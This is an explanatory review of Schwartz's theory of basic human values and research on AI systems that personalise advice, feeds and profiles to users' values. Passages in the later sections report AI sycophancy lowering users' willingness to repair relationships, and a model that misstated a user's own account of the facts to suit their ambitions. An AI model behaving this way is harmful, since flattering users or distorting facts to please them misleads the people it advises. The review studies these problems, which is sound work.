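Some neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested whether people distinguish the values within each cluster. For self-enhancement, only 22 of the 49 groups met all three standards. All 49 met them after the researchers allowed for overlap between particular questions, such as those about being ambitious and being successful. But the researchers made these adjustments after seeing the data, so the result is weaker evidence than if every group had met the standards without them.

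The short questionnaires separate the values less clearly. Schwartz and Cieciuch acknowledge that the 21-item PVQ distinguishes only seven of the ten values, so researchers have to merge some neighbouring values. In *From Human Needs to Value-Driven Preferences*, a study of food consumers, the reliability was 0.07 for conformity and 0.01 for tradition. Each value's score was the average of two almost unrelated answers, so it meant very little.

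Schwartz replies that neighbouring values on a continuum should overlap, but he still thinks some close distinctions are worth keeping. In his *Basic Human Values*, conformity means deferring to people one deals with often, such as parents or bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to customs and ideas from the past. A woman who keeps a religious fast to please her father might stop if he changed his mind, but one who keeps it out of tradition would not. An assistant would need to know the difference, but a two-item score is unlikely to reveal it.

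The circle's poorer fit in some populations is harder to dismiss. Countries with a lower Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, tended to match the average circle less closely. The correlation was 0.48 for the dimension of growth and self-protection. People in these countries also distinguished less clearly between achievement and the two kinds of power. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where resources are scarce, pursuing one's own interests is more necessary and more acceptable, so fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less. Other causes are possible. For example, the 400 respondents in Ghana answered in English, which many may not have spoken at home. Whatever the cause, a system that relies on the circle will probably make more mistakes about users in countries with a lower index.

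Even where the circle fits well overall, a single value can be out of place. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the 57-item PVQ to 9,590 people in China, more than half of them under 18. The four clusters were opposite each other as Schwartz predicts. But dependability, which he counts as half of benevolence, was between self-enhancement and conservation, across the map from the other half, caring. Wang and colleagues suggest that people in China see trustworthiness as both a condition of success and a duty of one's role. Security was close to universalism, perhaps because people connect their own safety with everyone's.

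The dependability questions had a reliability of only 0.55, so some of this shift could be noise, but Wang and colleagues note that the same shift appeared in Schwartz and Cieciuch's separate Chinese sample. A ten-value profile averages caring and dependability into one benevolence score, which for a Chinese user may combine two largely unrelated goals.

### What the list leaves out

Some cultures prize values that have no entry of their own on Schwartz's list, such as filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, counted 34 articles that used Schwartz's theory and 13 that measured filial piety separately. An assistant could not tell from a high score for tradition or benevolence that a user feels bound to live near their parents.

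Schwartz accepts that nobody can prove a list of values complete. He reports that researchers in 18 countries added values they thought his survey might be missing, and decided in advance which basic value each addition belonged to. The additions correlated with those basic values as expected, and no eleventh basic value emerged.

*Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* (de Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues, 2022) checked the list against Rokeach's 36 values. The researchers gave 453 students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa Rokeach's questionnaire and Schwartz's 21-item PVQ. Six of Rokeach's values did not fit Schwartz's model as the PVQ-21 measures it. Schwartz's longer questionnaires contain all six, so the researchers expect that these values would fit if they repeated the test with one of those. They left out Rokeach's "salvation" because students without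 a Protestant background might find it hard to relate to, so the test is weak evidence about religious goals.

Other psychologists collect a language's words for values from the dictionary, ask people to rate them, and use statistics to sort the words into groups. One team that did this in the Netherlands, Austria and Spain objected that Schwartz's list neglects beauty. In his reply, *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures* (2017), Schwartz largely dismisses the criticisms. He points out that the team's own groups left out security, which people put before other goals when they feel threatened. He also argues that his theory was never meant to list every value. It predicts that any value people name will fit on the circle next to compatible values.

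This reply is a better defence of the circle than of a profile of ten scores. A painter's love of beauty may well belong near universalism, where it fell in Schwartz's first survey. But an assistant that knew only the painter's universalism score could not tell whether they loved beauty, forests or social justice.

Critics also object to relying on self-reports. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* calls them unreliable and biased, and infers values from free text instead. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that the PVQ works even for people who have never put their values into words, because it asks indirectly. This only partly answers the objection, since the PVQ still depends on how well people know themselves. But programs that infer values from writing have so far agreed only modestly with people's own answers, and it is not clear that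 the programs are more accurate.

Rival questionnaires also rely on self-report, and they are not obviously more consistent. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* found reliabilities of 0.59 to 0.87 for Schwartz's nineteen values and 0.56 to 0.69 for the functional theory of values, which sorts 18 values into six types.

### One dilemma under different lists

Suppose Mara discovers that her brother hides part of his restaurant's income from the tax office, and she asks an assistant whether to report him. Her Schwartz profile has benevolence at +1.5, universalism at +1 and conformity at −0.5. This suggests that she will weigh her brother's welfare against fairness to other taxpayers, and that the law itself will matter less to her. The profile does not show what she thinks she owes him. Schwartz's examples of benevolence include both honesty, which here favours reporting him, and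 forgiveness, which favours not reporting him.

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed, deals with judgements of right and wrong rather than goals in general. It traces these judgements to a few intuitive concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. This suits Mara's case well, because it separates loyalty from care and contrasts both with fairness. The theory's standard questionnaire includes an item on whether people should be loyal to relatives who have done something wrong. But the theory would miss motives that are not moral. Mara may be afraid of losing money she has lent the restaurant, or may want a quiet life, and Schwartz's list covers both under security.

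A designer could also take the list from what people say to AI systems. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* used Claude to label the values in 308,210 conversations from February 2025. To protect privacy, it counted a user's value only if the user stated it outright. The record might contain "family unity" if Mara wrote that she could not bear to split the family, but it would contain nothing if she asked only about the penalties for tax fraud. The study found no user values in 54.9 percent of the conversations. The most common user values were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, which many users probably just wanted in a piece of writing or code.

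Claude's own answers yielded the longer list of 3,307 values. It included a counterpart to each of Schwartz's values, along with intellectual standards such as logical coherence, which lists of human values mostly lack. In 2026 the company condensed this list in Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*. Researchers first merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. Claude then marked which of these its answers expressed in 309,815 conversations, and a statistical method looked for values that tended to occur together. The result was four axes:

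| One end | Other end |
|---|---|
| Deference: accommodating what the user wants | Caution: guarding against risk and harm |
| Warmth: encouragement and care | Rigour: accuracy and precision |
| Depth: explaining fully | Brevity: doing only what the user asked |
| Candour: admitting uncertainty | Execution: giving a polished, confident answer |

These axes describe Claude's answers, not its users. An answer that comforted Mara would be towards the warm end, and one that warned her about false accusations would be towards the cautious end, but neither would show whether she puts her brother before other taxpayers. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, to isolate Claude's contribution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so the answer Mara got might depend partly on the language she wrote in. The axes are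 a coarse summary even of Claude, because all four together capture only 15 percent of the variation in its values.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman would instead ask Mara what she pays attention to when she chooses. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second reflects a value, because it concerns the kind of friendship the person wants to uphold.

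In one method, a chatbot interviews people about a question and writes each value they express on a "values card". Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser for that question. In a trial with 500 Americans, one question came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone wanted her to hear from her elders, a list of one-word values might record that as "tradition". The interviews produced a more specific criterion, which was whether the assistant could help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. An assistant can act on this criterion without telling her what to decide.

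Mara's card might include giving her brother a chance to put things right himself, which no score would show. But a card about her brother contains little about how she would choose a job, and it is hard to compare with another person's card. In the trial, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, which is evidence that they liked the process but not that the cards would predict anyone's decisions.

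### What a score leaves out

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine also needs to know why people hold their values. It calls for "thick" models of value, which would record how values support one another and distinguish values from passing tastes, addictions and social pressure. A thick model of Mara might record that she values honesty because it lets her family trust one another. It might also show whether she is tempted to stay silent because she loves her brother or because she fears what her relatives would do.

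Edelman and colleagues criticise preference rankings and values written as unstructured text, but part of their criticism also applies to Schwartz's scores. In their example, a person who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Schwartz's questionnaire would help by separating achievement from conformity, but it would give Mara the same 1.5 for benevolence whether she had thought hard about what she owes her family or had never questioned what they taught her.

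A score also leaves out what a value means to Mara, and this can reverse the advice even when her weights stay the same. Suppose a program uses only her weights for benevolence (1.5) and universalism (1), and gives silence a score of 0. If reporting her brother counts as a betrayal, its effect is −1 on benevolence and +1 on universalism, so it scores 1.5 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −0.5 and the program advises silence. If Mara believes that caring for someone means stopping them before they get into worse trouble, the effect on benevolence is +1, so reporting scores 1.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 and the program advises it.

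The best reply to this objection is that a rough vocabulary is useful because people share it. If an assistant underestimates how much religious users value tradition, researchers can discover the bias by comparing its estimates with many people's scores. They could not do this if each person's values were described only in that person's own terms. A user can also correct a short list quickly, without explaining their whole outlook.

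Edelman and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They point out that a system could ask endless questions about what someone prefers, so it needs a theory of values to choose which are worth asking. To learn whether a person has integrity, for example, it has to recognise that a choice between truth and kindness is revealing. Schwartz's list can provide a starting point for these questions. It would prompt an assistant to ask Mara about her brother's welfare, fairness to others and her own security, and she could then explain in her own words what each requires.

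Combining the ten scores with a user's own explanations is also more practical for now than building a full thick model. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, whereas a designer can already store scores and explanations together. When Mara's scores conflict with her explanation in a case like her brother's, the explanation is the better guide because she gave it with that case in mind.

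## What happens when an AI system adapts to a person's value profile?

An assistant could read all ten of Mara's value scores before every reply, but most of her values have nothing to do with any one question. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Rashon Poole and Farnaz Jahanbakhsh of the University of Michigan tested whether a language model's answers fit a person better when the model receives only the values relevant to the question.

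### Choosing which values to use

Their program first has a language model judge how relevant each of Schwartz's nineteen narrower values is to the question. A central value gets 1, a partly relevant one 0.5 and an irrelevant one 0. The program then combines this judgement with the person's profile:

score = centred score × relevance

The system keeps the two highest-scoring values. If no value is relevant, as in a request to convert miles to kilometres, the model answers as usual.

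Suppose Mara asks whether to move back to her home town to care for a parent. The table uses her ten-value profile and shows the values the question involves.

| Basic value | Mara's centred score | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Self-direction | +1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Security | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tradition | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 |

The program picks benevolence and self-direction. It also selects at most two relevant values with negative scores and instructs the model to rank them lower. Only tradition qualifies here, so the assistant would avoid telling Mara that daughters have always looked after their parents.

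The rule does not settle her question, though. Benevolence is a reason to move, self-direction is probably a reason to stay, and her scores for the two are equal. Poole and Jahanbakhsh require the model to recommend one side, so it would have to choose on some basis other than her scores. With nineteen values, the result could also depend on how Schwartz divides them. If Mara scored slightly higher on both halves of benevolence, caring and dependability, than on self-direction, those two would take both places and self-direction would be left out of the instructions.

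The formula puts irrelevant values above relevant ones when a question involves only values that the person ranks low. A question about a promotion might concern only power and achievement, which both have negative scores for Mara. Every irrelevant value would score 0, which is higher. Unless the program excludes zeros, it would pick two values that have nothing to do with the promotion.

### Three ways to change an answer

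The simplest way to use the selected values is prompting, which means putting their names and definitions in the model's instructions. The other two methods change the model's internal workings.

Activation steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. For each value, Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected about 137 pairs of short answers, one expressing the value and one not. They recorded the model's activations for both answers and found the main direction in which they differed. This direction is the value's steering vector. While the model writes, the program adds the vectors for the two selected values:

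new activations = old activations + strength × (vector for value 1 + vector for value 2)

An adapter is a small set of adjustable numbers that developers add to a model without changing the model's own numbers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one adapter for each of the nineteen values, using longer versions of the same pairs. Training made the model more likely to write the answer that expressed the value and less likely to write the other. The program then uses the adapters for the two selected values.

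Both methods assume that the effects of two values simply add up. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that conflicting values might partly cancel each other out, which could easily happen in a case like Mara's.

### How well the answers fitted

Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas for the test, each a conflict between values from two clusters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used most of these for training and kept 132 for the final comparison. They chose 152 profiles from their sample of 959 Americans, eight for each of the nineteen top values, and made the profiles as different as possible. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, then answered every dilemma for every profile.

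Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the person's scores, using only the values relevant to the dilemma. GPT-4o rated how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the model was given | Rank correlation with the profile | Reasoning |
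|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering vectors only | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Adapters only | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Selected values and steering vectors | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic details made almost no difference. Knowing Mara's gender, age and political party would have barely helped the model give answers that fit her values.

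Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all nineteen, but most of the advantage seems to come from specifying which relevant values should get less priority. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed the instruction about low-priority values in a smaller test, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with all nineteen values.

Even the best method's rankings were far from a close match to the person's own. Their rank correlation averaged slightly less than 0.6. In a dilemma involving four values, an answer has a correlation of 0.6 if it swaps the person's first and second values and also swaps their third and fourth.

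The ranking of the main methods was similar on two other models, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although the researchers tested only the prompts on Gemini. On Qwen, the selected values alone reached 0.541, and adapters raised this only to 0.593. This may be because Qwen follows instructions better than Llama. If so, a newer and more capable model might need little more than a good prompt, but the study did not test such a model.

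### Weaker reasoning and uneven fit

The better-fitting answers tended to be less well reasoned. Llama's average reasoning score fell from 4.00 without a profile to 3.41 with selected values and adapters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe the reasoning as adequate throughout, which is a 3 on their scale, but Qwen averaged 2.74 with selected values and steering vectors.

Human readers also gave lower scores, but the decline was smaller. In a study with 52 people, the average score was 4.10 without a profile, 4.04 with selected values and 3.88 with adapters as well. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o marks down advice that serves a person's own ambitions, although they had instructed it not to. The readers' scores are also not very reliable, because two people rating the same answer agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

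The fit was weaker for people who prize power or achievement. With the best method, the correlation averaged 0.41 for people whose top value was dominance, 0.43 for those who put achievement first and 0.61 for those who put nature first. Much of this gap existed before personalisation, since the correlations without a profile were −0.04 for dominance and 0.24 for nature. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the model's tendency to give cautious, prosocial answers makes self-enhancement values harder to express.

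Fifty-one people also rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly answers emphasised particular values. Putting the selected values in the prompt raised the average rating for those values from 4.44 to 4.62. Ratings of the other values hardly changed, so the effect was specific to the selected values. However, many users might not notice an increase of 0.19 points (calculated before rounding). Readers often disagree about which values a text expresses, which may have hidden part of the effect. The adapters might have produced a more visible change, but this study did not test them.

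### A better fit is not the same as better advice

All these results concern whether an answer expresses a person's values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not ask users whether the answers suited them, because people might have rated an answer highly for its clear writing or friendly tone instead. This keeps style from affecting the measure, but it also means the results don't show whether anyone received better advice or made a better decision.

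One of their examples shows why the difference matters. A person has won a six-month residency to document street vendors. They also deliver medicine to three older neighbours and help their sister with newborn twins. Others could take over these tasks, but the person says that would be "a scramble" and could cause small but real harms. The person's value profile puts achievement, self-direction and power over resources first.

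When the model had only the person's demographic details, it advised them to stay. Given the selected values, it favoured the residency and added that arrangements seemed to be in place for the people at home. The advice fits the profile, but the claim about arrangements misrepresents what the person said. A profile can reasonably change how much weight the model gives the neighbours' needs, but it should not change how the model describes them.

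Dilemmas like this are also a small part of what people ask chatbots. In 10,000 opening requests from real conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found 92 that asked for personal advice, 23 of which involved conflicting values. They would have missed conflicts that emerged later in a conversation. Still, a system would usually have little reason to consult a profile.

### Rewriting an answer without changing its facts

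One way to protect the facts is to write the answer before considering any values. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, leave the original language model unchanged and train a smaller one to rewrite its answers. One program estimates how strongly the original answer expresses each of Schwartz's ten values. Another turns an instruction, such as a request for more emphasis on conservation, into a change in those ten numbers:

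target values = values of the original answer + requested change

The rewriter then produces a new version. During training, it earns one reward for matching the target values and another for keeping the original meaning. A separate program checks the meaning by testing whether the original and the new version imply each other.

| Rewriter | Meaning preserved | Match with target values |
|---|---|---|
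| Qwen3 4B before training | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B after VISA training | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a simple prompt | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with detailed rules | 0.49 | 0.76 |

A score of 1 is perfect in both columns. Training made the rewriter much better at preserving meaning but only slightly better at matching the target values. Gemini matched the values better but changed more of the content. Human evaluators preferred VISA 57 percent of the time.

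A rewriter that must preserve meaning can change an answer's emphasis but will rarely change its recommendation. If the original answer advised Mara to move home, the new version would probably give the same advice but say more about her freedom to arrange the care as she liked. Preserving the meaning avoids errors like the one about the neighbours. But if the original recommendation ignored something Mara cares about, new wording would only make it sound more suitable. Chen and colleagues also took their target values from a dataset, not from the profiles of people who then read the answers.

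### Ranking a social media feed by values

Adapting a feed is simpler than adapting advice because the program only has to reorder existing posts. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how strongly each post supported each of the nineteen values, from 0 to 6. Users give each value a weight from −1 (show less of it) to 1 (show more). A post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings, like the one for Mara's two job offers.

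Suppose Mara gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5. A post about a colleague who won an award for helping sick neighbours might get 5 for caring and 4 for achievement. Its total score would be 5 − 2 = 3, lower than that of a post that also got 5 for caring but didn't mention an award.

The researchers tested whether people could tell the new feeds apart from X's own ranking. In the first study, 141 people compared two unlabelled feeds drawn from their own accounts and picked the one with more of a particular value. They were right 76.1 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6 percent of the time, and those who moved several, 61.5 percent. Combining values made their effect harder to see, as one would expect when some of the values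 conflict.

People's slider settings correlated with their PVQ scores at only 0.39 on average, so a system that set the sliders from a questionnaire would often get them wrong. People may not want to read about everything they value. Someone who cares about the safety of their country may still want fewer posts about threats to it.

The new order had almost no correlation with X's ranking (0.06). Shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation near 0, so this figure doesn't show that the feeds improved. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take it as a sign that current feeds do not reflect the values users want to see, but the content of the original feeds is stronger evidence for this. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in those feeds, while self-transcendence increased the most when users set the sliders.

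Each person used these feeds in a single session. A related browser extension reorders X as people scroll, but it offers 78 values from six other lists instead of Schwartz's. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, interviewed 12 people who had tried it, and ten preferred the full library to a single list. In a larger experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes and tended to ask for more cheerful, useful and high-quality posts and less spam. These are mostly preferences about content rather than guiding principles in life, so a feed may need a different list from the one that suits advice about a career or a parent.

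The best evidence from longer use comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested feeds that did not adapt to anyone's profile. In the study, 9,386 people kept a browser extension for at least a week on Facebook, X or Reddit. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five alternative rankings or to a control group. The new rankings could reduce polarisation without reducing engagement, which shows that changing a feed can affect people outside a laboratory. But the researchers chose the goals of these rankings, so the result does not show what would happen if each user's feed followed their own values.

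### Does fitted advice only confirm what people already think?

A system that always reasons from a person's own values may never give them a reason to reconsider those values. Mara, for example, might benefit from hearing about a family duty because she ranks tradition low. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise the same worry about feeds, where users might see only posts that reinforce their views.

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users, gives this objection some support. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship than those with a less agreeable one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found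 that information chosen to suit a user's hypothesis made the user more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

An assistant can, however, reason from someone's values without agreeing with their beliefs. Mara may believe that her parent can no longer live alone, and an assistant can take her concern for her parent seriously while still pointing out that a daily visit from a carer might be enough. The residency example shows how easily a model can confuse reasoning from values with agreement, since the model there fitted its account of the facts to the person's ambitions.

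In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice about dilemmas and preferred an adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended a different decision from the one those values seemed to support. This suggests that people do not only want confirmation, but it does not show that the advice improved their decisions. Arguing against a person's choice in terms they already accept could also be a powerful way to manipulate them. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) links shared values with persuasion in an online debating forum, which makes it more important that users consent to having their values profiled.

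Ordinary chatbots also seem less of an echo chamber than critics fear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that talking to an AI system made people's choices more alike on average, and more accurate where there was a correct answer. Choices converged less when the system was more sycophantic. The study acknowledges that sycophancy could do more harm on subjects closely tied to people's identity, and questions about values often are.

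Leaving out the profile does not make advice neutral either. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, 150 of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers had instructed the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Even so, the PVQ scores of people who chatted moved 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards openness and self-enhancement than the scores of people who only read the text.

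Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, and it had largely disappeared by the next dilemma. Centred scores for self-transcendence also fell, but only because people gave higher ratings overall. Their raw self-transcendence scores barely changed, so they had not become much less concerned about others. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain some of the effect. The direction of the shift is still surprising, because the models' own answers fitted self-enhancement worst in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests. The values expressed in a model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to how a conversation changes the user's values.

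For feeds, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can suppress a value compared with the rest of the population, and adding posts that express other values but that many different people appreciate. An AI adviser could similarly include the best argument from a value the person ranks low. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead prompt the model to play down such values, and that instruction accounts for much of its better fit. An assistant without the instruction would match Mara's profile less closely, but it could mention that her relatives may see moving home as a family duty and leave her to decide how much that matters.

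## How do systems attribute the wrong values to people, and what harm follows?

Misattribution means crediting a person with a value, or a strength of value, that they do not have. An assistant that plays down tradition when it advises Mara helps her only if she ranks tradition low. If her profile is wrong, the more closely the assistant follows it, the worse the advice gets. Misattribution has several causes, and each needs a different check.

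| Cause | How it shows | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence read as indifference | Low scores on subjects the person never raised | Letting the system leave a score blank |
| One setting taken for the whole person | Scores that change with the topic or the company | Comparing conversations from several settings |
| Constraint taken for choice | An apparent priority that disappears when the person has more money, time or freedom | Asking why they acted as they did |
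| Group membership used as a proxy | Nearly identical profiles for people of the same age, sex or country | Changing only the name or group and seeing whether the profile changes |
| The model's own leanings projected onto the user | Errors in the same direction for almost everyone | Comparing the profile with the model's answers when it has no information about the person |
| A past self treated as current | Advice that suits an old job, home or belief | Dating the evidence and asking again |

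### Too little evidence, or the wrong kind

A model that has to fill in every score will make some of them up. In the month-long chat study by Yun and colleagues, a man who had never mentioned national security got a low score for it. A model can also fill the gap with an average. In a *PrivacySIM* (2026) experiment, GPT-5.4 had to answer questions about healthcare privacy on behalf of a user it knew nothing about. According to a summary of its reasoning, it chose to "simulate a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes". An average is usually a safer guess than assuming the person doesn't care. But a reader of the finished profile can't tell whether a score of 4 is a guess or is based on months of conversation.

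Koo and colleagues found that the same person shows different values in different relationships. A single conversation can also affect a model's advice on an unrelated matter. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took thousands of real conversations between people and chatbots and added a question to the end of each, about salary, benefits, medicine, law or politics. The salaries that the models recommended differed by up to $20,000 depending on the earlier conversation. The conversation's topic, such as travel or a job search, predicted the answers better than the user's age, gender or other characteristics did. The study measured advice, not value profiles, but a profile based on one conversation is probably just as sensitive to its topic.

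Constraints are harder to detect because there is often no record of them. Mara's choice of the better-paid job seemed to show that she valued power until the system received information that she was supporting a parent.

A profile that was accurate when a system created it can also be wrong by the time the system uses it. Rahman and colleagues found that the effect of a chatbot conversation on people's reported values soon faded. If a system measured Mara's values just after such a conversation and kept the scores for a year, it would be storing the conversation's temporary effect.

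### Group membership as a proxy

Stereotyping is the best-studied of these errors. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play members of various groups and rate how closely replies to everyday questions matched its own thoughts. They converted the ratings into scores for Schwartz's values and compared these scores with those of 37,498 people in the European Social Survey.

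| Value | GPT-4o playing each group | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Men higher by 0.58 | Women higher by 0.11 |
| Conformity | Men higher by 0.51 | Difference of 0.02 |
| Self-direction | Women higher by 0.37 | Men higher by 0.03 |
| Hedonism | Left higher than right by 0.74 | Left higher by 0.03 |
| Stimulation | Left higher than right by 0.39 | Left higher by 0.07 |

GPT-4o and the survey respondents answered different questions, so the sizes of the gaps are only roughly comparable, but a difference in scale can't explain why the gap for tradition is reversed. Even a correct group difference would reveal little about one person. If scores within each sex have a standard deviation of 1 point, a randomly chosen woman values tradition more than a randomly chosen man about 53 percent of the time. A system relying on GPT-4o's gap would predict that the man values it more 66 percent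 of the time.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could predict 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions in the World Values Survey. The models made predictions with no information about the person, with details such as age, education, occupation and continent, or with a conversation about careers or investments. The researchers measured how well the predictions correlated with each person's answers, and how often the predictions were closer than the person's own answers to the typical answers of that person's group. The second figure is about 50 percent for real people drawn from the same group.

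| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, demographic details | Closer to the group, demographic details | Closer to the group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

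Demographic details improved the predictions of five of the seven models, but made predictions for people in the same group more alike. Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. Some of this similarity is statistically expected, because a program that knows only facts such as someone's age and education can do no better than predict what such people typically answer. It is a mistake to treat that prediction as knowledge of the individual.

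The lower figures after a conversation aren't evidence that the models had learned about the respondents, because another language model had written the conversations from the same demographic details. They contained none of the respondents' real opinions. GPT-5.1's predictions were less accurate after a conversation (0.539 for careers and 0.574 for investments) than with no information. Its answers had moved away from the group average but no closer to the person's own. In a further check with 80 real conversations, three of four models again moved away from the group average, but the check didn't measure accuracy.

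Models can also infer a person's demographic group from the topics they discuss. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated 14,000 conversations with three small models. The users asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits, and in some conversations every item was stereotypical of one group. The researchers used a probe on each model's activations to detect which group the model had assigned to the user. For Gemma 2 9B, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4 percent of those about neutral topics.

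Users could not reliably correct these assumptions by saying who they were. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests stereotypical of another gender, the probe found the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. Users also could not discover the assumption by asking about it. After users discussed stereotypical topics, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of their answers to questions such as "What is my race?". But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama for a story about a festival from their culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

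Models can make similar assumptions based on people's names and political parties. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites research in which models linked users' names to particular cultures, with pronounced biases towards Korean, Indian and Russian cultures. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated people's opinions as in real people's. The researchers made the simulated public more realistic by giving each member random priorities over six of Schwartz's values, a level of political engagement and some disagreements with their party. Because the priorities were random, they do not show what any real voter cares about.

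Stereotyping seems much weaker in ordinary conversations. In their 2026 study, Neplenbroek and colleagues found that where recommended salaries differed by a statistically significant amount, the gap between the most different groups averaged $360 and was at most $571. On the other subjects, the largest gap was about 5 percentage points. When Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, tried to infer seven characteristics of users from their conversations, it did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. The 2025 study probably showed more stereotyping because its simulated users made up to six stereotypical requests in a row, which few real people do.

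### The model's own leanings

To detect projection, researchers need to know how a model answers when it has no particular person to describe. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, language models that imitate real individuals using detailed information about them. Across 164 outcomes, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins' accuracy was 0.748 with all the information, 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with nothing about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The model's default answers therefore accounted for nearly all of the twins' advantage over chance. For a typical outcome, the twins' predicted differences between people correlated with the real differences at only 0.20.

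Han and colleagues found that most of the 44 models they tested favoured benevolence, security and self-direction by default, and gave less weight to tradition, power and achievement. The model in Yun and colleagues' study erred in a similar direction, possibly because it projected its own default values onto people. But a model that described a typical person instead of the individual might make many of the same errors. A good test would focus on values that the model ranks differently than most people do.

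The profile can also depend on which model infers it. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used two models to look for Schwartz's ten values in the morals that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o found none of the values in 35.9 percent of the morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8 percent. If an assistant switched from one model to the other, its users' profiles might change even if their values had not. Running both models and flagging their disagreements would catch some errors, but not those that both models make.

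### What ChatGPT stored about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues), presented at the ACM Web Conference 2026, examined what ChatGPT had stored in its memory. Eighty people used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to the researchers. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries, which belonged to 65 of the participants.

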